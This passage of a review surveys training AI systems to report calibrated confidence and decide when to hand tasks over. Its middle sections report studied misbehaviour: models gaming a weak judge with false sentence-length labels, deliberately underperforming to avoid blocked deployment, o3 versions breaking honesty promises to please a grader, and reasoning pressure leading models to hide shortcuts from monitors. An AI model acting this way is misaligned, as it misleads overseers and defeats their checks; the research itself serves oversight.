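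After conventional training, a model's token probabilities can still contain some information about whether its answers are correct. In Damani and colleagues' conventionally trained model, the average probability of the answer's tokens was poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.36, but its AUROC on the training questions was 0.72. An engineer could have corrected those values afterwards, but could not have done the same for the stated confidence because it hardly varied.

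Hu and colleagues point out that a model taught to reply "I don't know" may withhold knowledge it has, while one trained only on correct answers has to guess. A reward based on the model's stated probabilities avoids this choice, since the model can give its best answer and report how likely that answer is to be right.

### Rewarding the true probability

The Brier score can serve as such a reward if the developer subtracts it from the model's total. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states confidence *c*, the expected penalty derived earlier is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)², which is smallest when *c* equals *p*.

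However, the model produces the answer as well as the confidence, so it can also change *p*. The remaining penalty, *p*(1 − *p*), is zero when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. A model with a 40% chance of success receives an average penalty of 0.24 if it reports 40% confidence. It would receive no penalty if it gave an answer certain to be wrong and reported 0% confidence. Training on the Brier penalty alone could therefore teach a model to give wrong answers consistently.

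Damani and colleagues solve this by adding the usual reward for correctness. With *y* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Reward = *y* − (*c* − *y*)²

The expected value of *y* is *p*, so the expected reward is:

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)² = *p*² − (*c* − *p*)²

Stating the true probability of being right removes the second term and leaves *p*², which increases as the system gets better at answering. The best policy is therefore to give the answer most likely to be right and report its probability honestly. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same combination.

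Only some proper scoring rules work here. The logarithmic score gives a penalty of −ln(*c*) for a right answer and −ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one. The table gives the expected reward for a model whose stated confidence always equals its true probability of being right.

| Chance of being right | Brier penalty alone | Correctness minus Brier penalty | Correctness minus logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
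| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the logarithmic penalty, a model whose best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right would earn more reward on average by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. A larger reward for correctness would lower that threshold but never eliminate it, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, so the reward for a right answer can outweigh it.

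The combined reward also gives more credit for improvement on problems the model already usually solves. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. The ordinary reward adds 0.10 in both cases. A developer who mainly wants a model to make progress on very hard problems might therefore need to give correctness more weight.

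Damani and colleagues had a model write its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence value. They compared it with a conventionally trained model, and with that same conventional model paired with another model trained to predict whether the conventional model's answers were right.

| Training | Accuracy, same kind of questions | ECE / AUROC | Accuracy, other questions | ECE / AUROC |
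|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 / 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 / 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 / 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 / 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with a second model for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 / 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 / 0.58 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 / 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 / 0.68 |

The combined reward barely reduced accuracy. On familiar questions, the second model did nearly as well as the model trained with this reward, but using it requires running two large models. On unfamiliar questions, the model trained with the combined reward was clearly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its confidence on those questions was still off by an average of 21 percentage points, so users would need to recalibrate it before relying on it.

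When Damani and colleagues trained a model on mathematics, they also tried a short warm-up in which the model imitated 500 analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1. This gave the best calibration, but accuracy on other subjects fell considerably. They suspect the imitation made the model forget some of what it knew.

### Scoring confidence against the whole attempt

For an agent, the outcome may be known only after dozens of steps. Hathidara, whose tests of an untrained agent appeared earlier, trained the same agent to predict that outcome. In each round, the agent attempted four household tasks six times each. Every step inherited the result of its attempt, so a confidence of 80% earned a Brier reward of 0.96 at any step of a successful attempt and 0.36 at any step of a failed one. The training then compared attempts at the same task:

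Credit for a step = (attempt's outcome − average outcome for the task) + (step's confidence reward − average confidence reward for the task)

If two of the six attempts succeed, the first part is 0.67 for the successes and −0.33 for the failures. If all six fail, it is zero for every attempt, and the agent gains credit only by stating lower confidence.

After 120 rounds, the ECE over all steps had fallen from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on which of four versions of the reward Hathidara used. An agent rewarded only for writing its confidence in the right format showed no such improvement. None of the versions measurably reduced the agent's success rate, which stayed near 20%.

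Much of the fall in ECE came from learning how rarely the agent succeeded. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, while the untrained agent's average confidence was 47.5%. An agent that always stated 5.7% confidence would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents' Brier scores ranged from 0.044 to 0.054, so the worst of them did no better than that agent would.

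Part of the remaining error may come from a small bonus that two versions gave the agent for confidence near 50%, to discourage it from always stating 0% or 100%. In the simpler of these versions, the bonus moves the confidence that earns the most reward from *p*, the agent's chance of success, to (*p* + 0.2) ÷ 1.4. An agent certain to fail would do best to state 14%. Both versions ended with an ECE of about 0.115, twice that of the two versions that instead rewarded the agent for confidence that differed from the task's average.

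The agent also became better at discrimination, mostly by recognising difficult tasks sooner. Pooled AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79 over the first three steps, and from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70 at the first step alone. Before training, the agent had stated exactly 50% at the first step on all 64 tasks in a test without random token selection. But Hathidara found no clear improvement in the agent's ability to tell a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. Only 7 to 13 tasks were suitable for that comparison, so it could have missed a small gain.

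The reward helps explain this pattern. When all six attempts at a task fail, training lowers the agent's confidence at every step, including the first. The agent can learn from this that the task is hard, but not what distinguishes a promising attempt.

The same training produced a different result in TextWorld, a set of text-based games. The agent got better at comparing attempts at the same task over the first three steps, but not over whole attempts. The share of games it completed also rose, from 14.6% to 26.2%. Better foresight within a task is therefore possible, but one successful environment is not enough to show when to expect it.

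Hathidara also trained agents on recorded attempts at a simulated shopping task and compared six formulas for the confidence reward. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.88, with overlapping margins of error. One formula, the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, encourages exaggerated confidence values. It still did well because AUROC depends only on the order of the values, which exaggeration need not change. A developer who needs accurate probabilities should use a proper rule.

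### Preserving the ability being assessed

Training a model to judge its own ability can change that ability. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, studied this problem with six models that had to decide, before answering a question, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system. They created the training labels by having each model attempt every question five times. A mathematics question counted as solvable if at least one answer was right. A multiple-choice science question needed three right answers, because guessing succeeds more often.

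Yang and colleagues then compared two ways of teaching the decision. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the correct label. In reinforcement learning, it wrote a short rationale and a decision, and received a reward of 1 if the decision matched the label and −1 if it did not. After training, they tested the models' problem-solving again and judged each decision against what the model could now do.

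Fine-tuning on bare labels severely reduced most models' performance. On average, the models kept 33.7% of their original performance in mathematics and 19.9% in science. One model kept 2.1% of its mathematical performance, while another kept 89.2%. Models trained by reinforcement learning averaged 100.8% and 102.0% of their original performance. Models fine-tuned on labels with written rationales kept 83% to 91%.

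A model's self-assessment can match its training labels and still be wrong if the model has lost the ability those labels recorded. For example, it may learn that it can solve a certain equation but forget how to solve equations. In one case, Yang and colleagues observed a model fitting the old labels more and more closely while its ability declined.

They therefore tried gentler kinds of fine-tuning, such as training only a small set of added parameters, penalising departures from the original model, or mixing in ordinary problem-solving examples. They also trained a probe that left the model unchanged. The table gives the results in mathematics for two sizes of Qwen3. The assessment score, macro F1, has a maximum of 1 and averages how well a model identifies the questions it can solve and those it cannot.

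| Training | Assessment score, smaller / larger model | Problem-solving kept, smaller / larger model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 / 0.51 | 100% / 100% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added parameters | 0.73 / 0.62 | 99.0% / 100.1% |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty for change | 0.63 / 0.66 | 90.6% / 97.5% |
| Fine-tuning mixed with problem-solving | 0.63 / 0.75 | 94.6% / 100.2% |
| Separate probe | 0.70 / 0.71 | 100% / 100% |
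| Reinforcement learning | 0.84 / 0.85 | 100.3% / 102.8% |

Preserving the model's ability did not close the gap, so reinforcement learning had some further advantage. This advantage was less consistent in science, where fine-tuning with rationales produced better assessments in the largest Qwen model.

The fixed labels probably helped too, because they recorded what the model could do before training. If the researchers had updated the labels during training, the model could have earned a reward by getting worse, since that would have made "pass it on" the correct decision. A Brier penalty used alone could be exploited in a similar way.

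Training also provides new evidence on whether forecasts reflect a model's own ability or only how hard a question looks. Yang and colleagues took models trained on mathematics or science and had them assess 722 programming problems. They measured how often each model and an unrelated one, OLMoE, solved each problem in 32 attempts. A model's decisions about whether to attempt a problem had a partial correlation of 0.22 to 0.32 with its own success rate, controlling for OLMoE's. The partial correlation with OLMoE's success rate, controlling for the model's own, was only 0.04 to 0.09. The model's decisions also scored 0.05 to 0.06 higher than a rule that skipped the same number of problems, choosing those OLMoE solved least often.

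This is better evidence of model-specific knowledge than most prompting experiments provide, but it does not show that the model has privileged access to its own workings. Another model trained on the same labels might have learned the same strengths and weaknesses.

### Confessions

All these rewards require a record of which answers or attempts succeeded. Often nobody has one, especially for questions such as whether an agent followed the intent of an instruction. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method for these cases.

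After the model gives its main answer, a further message prompts it to write a confession. The model lists the instructions it should have followed, including implicit ones, assesses whether it met each of them, and describes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A second model scores the confession only for honesty, and the confession does not affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated on a test can therefore keep the reward for its answer and earn a separate reward for admitting that it cheated.

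OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all cases, so the share of violations it failed to confess would be higher. For example, if the model had broken instructions in half the cases, it would have failed to confess 8.8% of its violations.

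The second model can make mistakes, so a false confession might also earn a reward. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why they still expect honesty to win. Suppose a programming problem is so hard that an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. The trick earns more. In the confession, however, the model no longer has to solve the problem. If a lie has a 50% chance of being accepted, honesty earns more whenever:

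Chance that the judge accepts an honest confession > chance that it accepts a lie

Barak and colleagues argue that this condition usually holds because a model that used a trick can point to it. The judge then only has to check that admission, which is easier than searching the whole answer for faults. The argument depends on the judge, though. Advani's judges gave too much weight to confident closing messages, and a judge with the same weakness might rate a fluent denial above an awkward admission.

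OpenAI tested the argument by using a weak judge to grade both the answers and the confessions. In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, so the model learned to add "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of its length. One letter opened with an 11-word sentence labelled "(12)". As training continued, the judge missed more of these violations in the answers. But the confessions, graded by the same judge, became more accurate until the model admitted nearly all its violations.

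The experiment supports the argument in cases where a fault is easy to admit and check. A subtle flaw in a long piece of research could be much harder for the model to admit and for the judge to check.

Barak and colleagues also compared a model's confessions before and after training. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to connect the misbehaviour to a specific instruction it had broken, whereas the untrained model often said it was unsure. Confessions appeared to get worse after training in one test, where the model was told that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment, which gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. The trained model often admitted giving wrong answers but left out the reason.

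Most missed confessions came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. This limits the method to faults the model can recognise. Training a model to confess might reduce overclaims and deliberate omissions, but it cannot reveal that a faulty test tool gave the agent wrong results.

The fixed form of a confession also limits what it can reveal. Barak and colleagues note that a model may answer developers' questions honestly while problems they didn't think to ask about stay hidden. A model's written reasoning can sometimes expose these problems. A monitor that read the reasoning did better than one that read the confession in many early tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer. Confessions still worked when the model had written no reasoning, so they could become more useful if future models reason less visibly.

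### When training changes what a model reveals

A reward for honesty may teach a model to be honest, or to do whatever it believes the grader wants. The two behaviours look the same as long as the grader rewards honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separates them by changing what models believe about their grader. The researchers trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other reversed the two preferences. They did not state the preferences in the prompt because models can recognise such a statement as a test.

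The method was applied to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capability-focused training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest with a supervisor and breaking it to complete a programming task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
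| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Later versions also tended to side more with the grader in a wider set of 14 programming tests. Their responses to conflicts between other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little, so they had not simply become more sensitive to everyone's preferences.

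A model that follows its grader will probably confess if it believes the grader rewards honesty, as the 9% figure suggests. But it might stop if it starts to believe that reporting no misbehavior earns a higher reward, so developers need to test confessions under both beliefs. The versions of o3 in this study had no safety training, so the figures do not show how often a released model would behave this way.

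Training that puts direct pressure on a model's written reasoning can lead the model to leave more of its shortcuts unmentioned. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small training run of this kind that was not part of any production model. During the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

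Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating less. If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning made the model mention them less often.

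OpenAI's separate reward for confessions is meant to avoid such pressure, because nothing in a confession can lower the reward for the main answer. Developers could unintentionally undo this protection by using confessions to find bad answers and then penalising those answers in later training. Admitting a fault would then lead to a penalty, and the model might learn to leave it out.

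## Deciding when to proceed, retry or hand over

Even with an accurate estimate of its chance of success, a system needs to consider the value of success, the consequences of failure and the value of a handover, which means passing the task to a person or another system. A 70% chance may be high enough for sorting photographs but far too low for deleting files.

### The threshold for acting

Suppose success is worth *G* points, failure costs *L* points and handing over is worth *V* points. If the chance of success is *p*, acting is better than handing over when:

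*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* > *V*

Adding *L* to both sides and dividing by *G* + *L* gives the threshold:

*p* > (*V* + *L*) ÷ (*G* + *L*)

With *G* = 10, *L* = 20 and *V* = 2, the threshold is 22 ÷ 30, or about 0.73. The system in the earlier 100-task example states 90% confidence on 60 tasks and succeeds on 70% of them. It states 50% confidence on the other 40 and succeeds on 30%. If it compares its stated confidence with the threshold, it acts on the 60 easier tasks and hands over the rest.

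| Policy | 60 easier tasks | 40 harder tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the stated confidence | 42 × 10 − 18 × 20 = 60 | 40 × 2 = 80 | 140 |
| Hand over everything | 60 × 2 = 120 | 40 × 2 = 80 | 200 |
| Act only where success will follow | 42 × 10 + 18 × 2 = 456 | 12 × 10 + 28 × 2 = 176 | 632 |

Overconfidence lowers this system's score by 60 points. Correcting its confidence values would recover those points, but the system would then never act. The much larger gain in the last row would require perfect discrimination.

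If a failure loses 15 points instead of 20, the threshold falls to 17 ÷ 25, or 0.68. Acting on the easier tasks now earns 150 points and handing them over earns 120, so the overconfident system is right to act on them. An engineer therefore needs good estimates of both the penalty for failure and the chance of success.

All three values must also be measured from the same starting point. In an example from Canal and colleagues, a person can keep $20 or pay it to open a box that contains either $100 or nothing. They say the person should open the box if the chance that it is full is above 25%, because they compare an $80 profit from a full box with the $20 kept by walking away. This subtracts the original $20 from one side only. Measured from the $20 the person already has, a full box gains $80, an empty one loses $20 and walking away changes nothing, so the threshold is 20 ÷ 100, or 20%.

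### From Chow's rule to learning to defer

Chow's rejection rule of 1970 is a special case of this threshold. Lin and colleagues explain that it applies to a classifier when the penalty is 1 for an error, zero for a right answer and a fixed amount λ, below one half, for declining. Setting *G* = 0, *L* = 1 and *V* = −λ gives a threshold of 1 − λ. If the penalty for declining is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the classifier should answer when its confidence is above 80%.

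Chow's rule treats every refusal as equally costly. In practice, the value of a handover depends on how well the helper would do. Suppose the helper succeeds with probability *q* and asking costs *k* points. Then *V* = *qG* − (1 − *q*)*L* − *k*, and the system should act when:

*p* > *q* − *k* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

If the helper succeeds 80% of the time and asking loses 2 points, *V* = 8 − 4 − 2 = 2, the value used above. But if a failure loses only 15 points, the helper's failures also lose less, so *V* rises to 3 and the threshold is 0.72. The system should then hand over the 60 easier tasks after all.

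The system should therefore compare itself with the helper on each task. It should keep a task with a 40% chance of success if the helper has only a 35% chance, and it may be better to hand over a task with a 90% chance if the helper almost never fails. In research on learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues began in 2018, researchers train the system and its handover rule together to minimise their combined loss. Mozannar and Sontag showed in 2020 that some common training formulas based on confidence can miss the best rule even with unlimited data. Their solution treats "defer" as an extra answer the system can choose. The delegation training described earlier was simpler, because it labelled each question only by whether the model could solve it and assumed that the stronger system would do better.

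A human helper's confidence is a poor guide to *q*. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), 27 people supervised an exploring robot and could intervene. Novices rated their confidence at 7.0 on average, about the same as experts (6.8) and well above people with intermediate experience (4.2). Yet novices' interventions led to worse results than experienced participants' interventions did, and in some scenarios worse than the robot achieved alone. Only 19 participants gave confidence ratings, so the averages are rough.

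### Decisions partway through a task

Unlike a classifier that declines to answer, an agent that stops halfway through a task may already have changed the world. Suppose handing over is worth 2 points before the gearbox robot sets off, but −10 once it is in a busy corridor, where stopping would block the way. With *G* = 10 and *L* = 20, the threshold falls from 0.73 to 0.33. A robot with a 50% chance of success should therefore hand over at the start but keep going in the corridor.

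A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed that requests for confirmation can hold up traffic when many driverless cars make them at once, even if each request may be reasonable on its own. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask for confirmation before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed, and the delayed replies added to the congestion. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) reports that cars stopped where they were or pulled over, some blocking intersections, and that Waymo suspended the service until Sunday evening.

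An agent has more reason to hand over before an irreversible step, because a helper can stop it from sending the wrong email but cannot recall the email afterwards. An alarm is useful only while recovery is still possible, so Lin and colleagues treat handover in long tasks as an optimal-stopping problem, in which the agent decides at every step whether to stop or continue and learn more. The handover may also be brief. In *ReDAct* (2026), a small model passes individual uncertain actions to a larger one and does the rest of the task itself. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) applies optimal stopping while a model is still writing an answer, using signals such as the uncertainty of each token to decide when to call a stronger model.

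These decisions depend on how much intervening would help, not only on the chance of failure. Two agents might both be 60% likely to fail, but one has misunderstood a request and could be corrected with a short question, while the other has already sent a customer the wrong file. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Calibration Is Not Control* that recalibration cannot separate such cases, because it gives both the same new value. They trained a program to predict the benefit of intervening instead of the risk of failure, leaving its inputs and design unchanged. On simulated household chores, this reduced regret (the shortfall from the best available choice) from 0.51 to 0.09. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning problems, where intervening made less difference.

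### What can follow an alarm

A system that is unsure whether it will succeed at a task can gather evidence before deciding whether to act. Suppose success gains 10 points (*G*), failure loses 20 (*L*) and handing over gains 2 (*V*). With a 70% chance of success, acting has an expected value of 1 point, so handing over is better. If the system could use a check that subtracts 1 point but predicts the outcome with certainty, it could act when the check predicted success and hand over otherwise. The expected value would then be 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 − 1 = 6.6 points. A check that could not change the decision would only lower the expected value by 1 point.

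When the doubt concerns what the user wants, the agent can ask. Lin and colleagues describe a method that chooses the question with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about the user's intent:

Value of a question = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the answer

The agent asks a question only if the answer would reduce its uncertainty enough to justify interrupting the user. If "delete the old reports" has two equally likely meanings, asking which one the user means removes all 0.69 nats of uncertainty, while asking about the format of the confirmation message removes none.

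Retrying works best when chance caused the failure. If a robot succeeds at a grasp 70% of the time and each attempt is independent, it has a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts. But if the first attempt failed because the handle was wet, the second will probably fail too.

Interrupting an agent can also ruin an attempt that was going well. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) used a small separate model to predict whether three agents would fail. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, a program either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. The predictor had an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. But on questions that required facts from several articles, the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, fell from 64.0% to between 34.7% and 38.5%, depending on the intervention. None of the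 three agents improved on these questions.

Vasudev and colleagues explain the result with three rates. The agent fails a share *f* of tasks when left alone. Intervening rescues a share *r* of those failures but disrupts a share *d* of the attempts that would have succeeded:

Change in success rate = *f* × *r* − (1 − *f*) × *d*

Intervening therefore helps only when *f* > *d* ÷ (*r* + *d*). Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating the three rates in a pilot of about 50 tasks. In their pilot on household chores, an agent using Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time, with *r* at about 12% and *d* at about 56%. The failure rate was above the threshold of 82%, so they expected a gain. In the full test of 202 tasks, warnings raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. The estimate of *d* was uncertain because the agent completed only about one pilot task in ten. Even so, a pilot like this could have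 prevented the large losses on the article questions.

### Whether models can correct their own answers

A language model can also respond to doubt by revising its answer without new outside information. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked five models to reconsider their answers to several kinds of problem. One kind was a logic puzzle in which the solver assigns true or false values to satisfy a list of conditions. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The table compares these puzzles with multiple-choice reasoning questions. Each cell gives the share of all questions on which revision changed a wrong answer to a right one, followed by the share on which it did the reverse.

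| Model | Logic puzzles | Multiple-choice reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5% / 2.1% | 8.5% / 9.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% / 0% | 12.8% / 13.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5% / 0.4% | 7.0% / 3.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6% / 0.4% | 15.5% / 9.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 3.0% / 0% | 4.0% / 2.9% |

Revision removed about two thirds of the errors on the logic puzzles, averaged across the models. On the multiple-choice questions, two models became slightly less accurate. In a broad reasoning benchmark, revision helped more on tasks whose answers were easier to verify, with a correlation of 0.65. This figure is only indicative, because two language models rated how verifiable each task was.

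The formula for interventions also explains Claude Haiku's result. The model first answered 35% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Revision corrected about 20% of its wrong answers but made 38% of its right ones wrong, so revising an answer raises expected accuracy only when the answer has more than a 66% chance of being wrong. The average chance was 65%, so revising every answer lowered accuracy slightly. Revising only the answers most likely to be wrong could have raised it, if the model's confidence had identified them.

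Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with other uses of the extra computation, such as taking a vote among several fresh answers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from making a second attempt, not from detecting the mistake.

It is unclear whether stronger models are better at correcting the errors they still make. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave models 500 mathematics problems each. GPT-3.5 solved 66% of the problems and corrected 26.8% of its errors, whereas a DeepSeek model solved 94% and corrected 16.7%. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. However, the DeepSeek model made only about 30 errors and corrected about five, too few to establish a difference. All the models became worse at correcting their errors when they were told where the errors were.

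*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that self-correction improved models' answers both with and without external sources, but more steadily with them. Current evidence supports letting a model revise an answer when it can check the result against explicit conditions. For other answers, it is safer to run a test or consult a source before replacing the original.

### Backup controllers

Robots and vehicles can also switch to a simpler controller. Engineers may be unable to prove that a neural network always drives safely, but they can often verify a program that only brakes in a straight line. The more capable controller runs by default, while a monitor checks whether the simpler one must take over.

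The monitor must switch to the backup controller while the backup can still prevent harm. A vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 10² ÷ (2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. If switching takes half a second, the vehicle travels another 5 metres before it brakes, so the monitor must start the switch while at least 15 metres of road are clear. This test uses speed and distance instead of the main controller's confidence, so it can work even when the main controller is confidently wrong.

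The guarantee covers only the conditions the engineers assumed. On ice, the same vehicle needs more than 15 metres to stop, and a faulty distance sensor can make the monitor fail. The backup action also has to suit the situation, and in the Cruise accident, pulling over did not.

### How self-assessments change people's reliance

When a system hands over to a person, the outcome depends on how that person uses the system's report. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, recruited 155 people online to guide a simulated robot past craters on a partly hidden map. Participants could steer, let the robot drive itself or abort the task. Before some tasks, the robot reported its confidence on a five-level scale from "very bad" to "very good". For some participants this report came from 100 simulated runs, and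 for others the program chose it at random. Everyone also completed tasks without a report.

Participants had significantly fewer failures and aborted more often with informed reports than without reports. They started each task with 5 bonus points and lost all 5 for a failure, 3 for aborting and 0.1 for each manual move. Letting the robot drive was therefore better than aborting only if the robot had more than a 40% chance of success, so many of the extra aborts may have been sensible. The statistical test treated tasks as independent even though each person completed several, which may make the result look more certain than it is.

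Conlon and colleagues also measured how participants divided the driving:

Control proportion = (robot's moves − person's moves) ÷ all moves

If the robot makes 30 moves and the person makes 10, the proportion is 0.5. Participants took more control after "bad" or "very bad" reports than after better ones, but they tended to do so whether or not the reports were accurate. Poor self-assessment can therefore lead people to take over when the robot is doing well and to trust it when it is about to fail.

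Informed reports raised trust ratings only slightly, and the increase could have arisen by chance. The robot's driving affected them much more. *‘I’m Confident This Will End Poorly’* (2022), a conference paper by the same researchers, does report increased trust, so the size of the reports' effect on trust is uncertain. The improvement in decisions is better supported because it agrees with the doughnut-truck experiment described earlier.

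Better self-assessment can also help when the machine's skill stays the same. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, had people work with two image classifiers that were both 80% accurate. One used its ordinary output probability as its confidence, while the other had a separate network trained to predict whether its label was right. Each classifier indicated whether it needed help, and the participant had five seconds to decide whether to label the image. The table gives averages per 50-image session in the first round, which had eight participants.

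| Result | Ordinary confidence | Trained self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of person and classifier together | 90% | 95% |
| Times the person took over unnecessarily | 9.4 | 4.1 |
| Classifier errors the person let through | 4.8 | 2.4 |

Trust was about 34% higher with trained self-assessment. A second round with eight more people had similar results. All 16 participants were scientists or engineers with AI experience at one laboratory, and they did nothing else during the task. The benefit could be smaller for a supervisor who has other work and checks the machine only occasionally.

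### Alarm fatigue and misplaced trust

People can review only a limited number of handovers. Suppose they can take 40 of the tasks in the 100-task example, with *L* = 20. The system should then give them the 40 harder tasks and act on the other 60, which still earn 1 point each on average. The total is 140, the same as the overconfident system earned, but with this limit on reviews it is the best available result. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies this problem with experts who answer questions from a queue of limited length. The best decision depends on the length of the queue as well as the model's confidence.

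Too many requests can also make each review worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who tire as alarms accumulate and finds that sending them everything is not the safest policy. Suppose 10 of an agent's 100 proposed actions are dangerous. If the agent flags 30 actions, including 9 of the dangerous ones, and the reviewer catches 90% of those 9, about 2 dangerous actions get through, including the one that wasn't flagged. If it flags all 100 and the tired reviewer catches only 60% of the dangerous ones, 4 get through. The study used real scored actions but simulated the reviewers' fatigue, so it does not show what share of actions an agent should flag for real reviewers.

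*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to test whether reviewers still notice them. It also proposes rotating people between tasks and choosing reviewers who do not benefit from approving the work. Users who manually approve fewer actions are not necessarily paying less attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users auto-approve actions more often but also interrupt agents more often.

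An attentive reviewer can still look at the wrong evidence. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but often did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied greatly. An agent's request for approval would be more useful if it included the doubtful claim and the test that could disprove it.

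### When a self-assessment can decide alone

A system can reasonably rely on its self-assessment alone when mistakes do little harm or are easy to undo, and results on similar tasks show that the assessment is accurate near the threshold. For instance, an agent that tries out a change in a separate copy of a program can discard the copy if the change fails.

Larger losses make this kind of evidence much harder to obtain. With *G* = 10, *V* = 2 and *L* = 1,000, the threshold is 99.2%, so a stated confidence of 99% is not enough for an action such as deleting the only copy of a company's records. An evaluator would need about 380 attempts without a failure, all similar to the next attempt, to show with 95% confidence that the system's failure rate is below the remaining 0.8%.

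An independent check can make such an action worthwhile. If the true chance of success is 95%, acting without a check loses 40.5 points on average. Suppose using a check subtracts 1 point, and the check never rejects a good action and catches 90% of failures in time for a handover. Acting with the check then gains about 3.6 points on average, more than the 2 points for handing over at once. If the check catches only 60% of failures, acting still loses about 11 points on average.

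The check also needs independent evidence. Israelsen and colleagues warn that a machine assessing itself can, at best, detect only what its designers built it to look for. A second sensor, a software test or a record the agent cannot edit can reveal errors that the agent's own assessment misses.

Developers can also decide in advance which actions need a check. Lin and colleagues describe capability gating, which withholds whole classes of irreversible operations according to their risk. This limits the worst harm even when confidence estimates are poor. The Singapore Consensus describes agents that pause before consequential actions and continue only after a person has made an explicit, recorded decision. An agent with these limits could prepare a list of a thousand files to delete, but it could not delete any until a person had checked the list against the original request.

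## How public funding calls have shaped the research

Several of the robot studies described earlier were publicly funded, and their funders had differing aims. Between 2018 and 2021, three programmes supported research on machines that assess themselves. The US Navy funded SUCCESS, a university project on how proficient robots are at their tasks. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, ran a programme called Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML). The European Innovation Council (EIC), which funds early-stage technology for the European Union, issued a challenge called "Awareness Inside".

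| | SUCCESS | CAML | Awareness Inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2018 | 2019 | 2021 |
| Funding | $7.5 million | $20.9 million | €29.4 million |
| Recipients | One team from four universities | Four contractors | Eight groups of partners |
| Planned length | Five years | Four years | Three to four years |

### SUCCESS and proficiency

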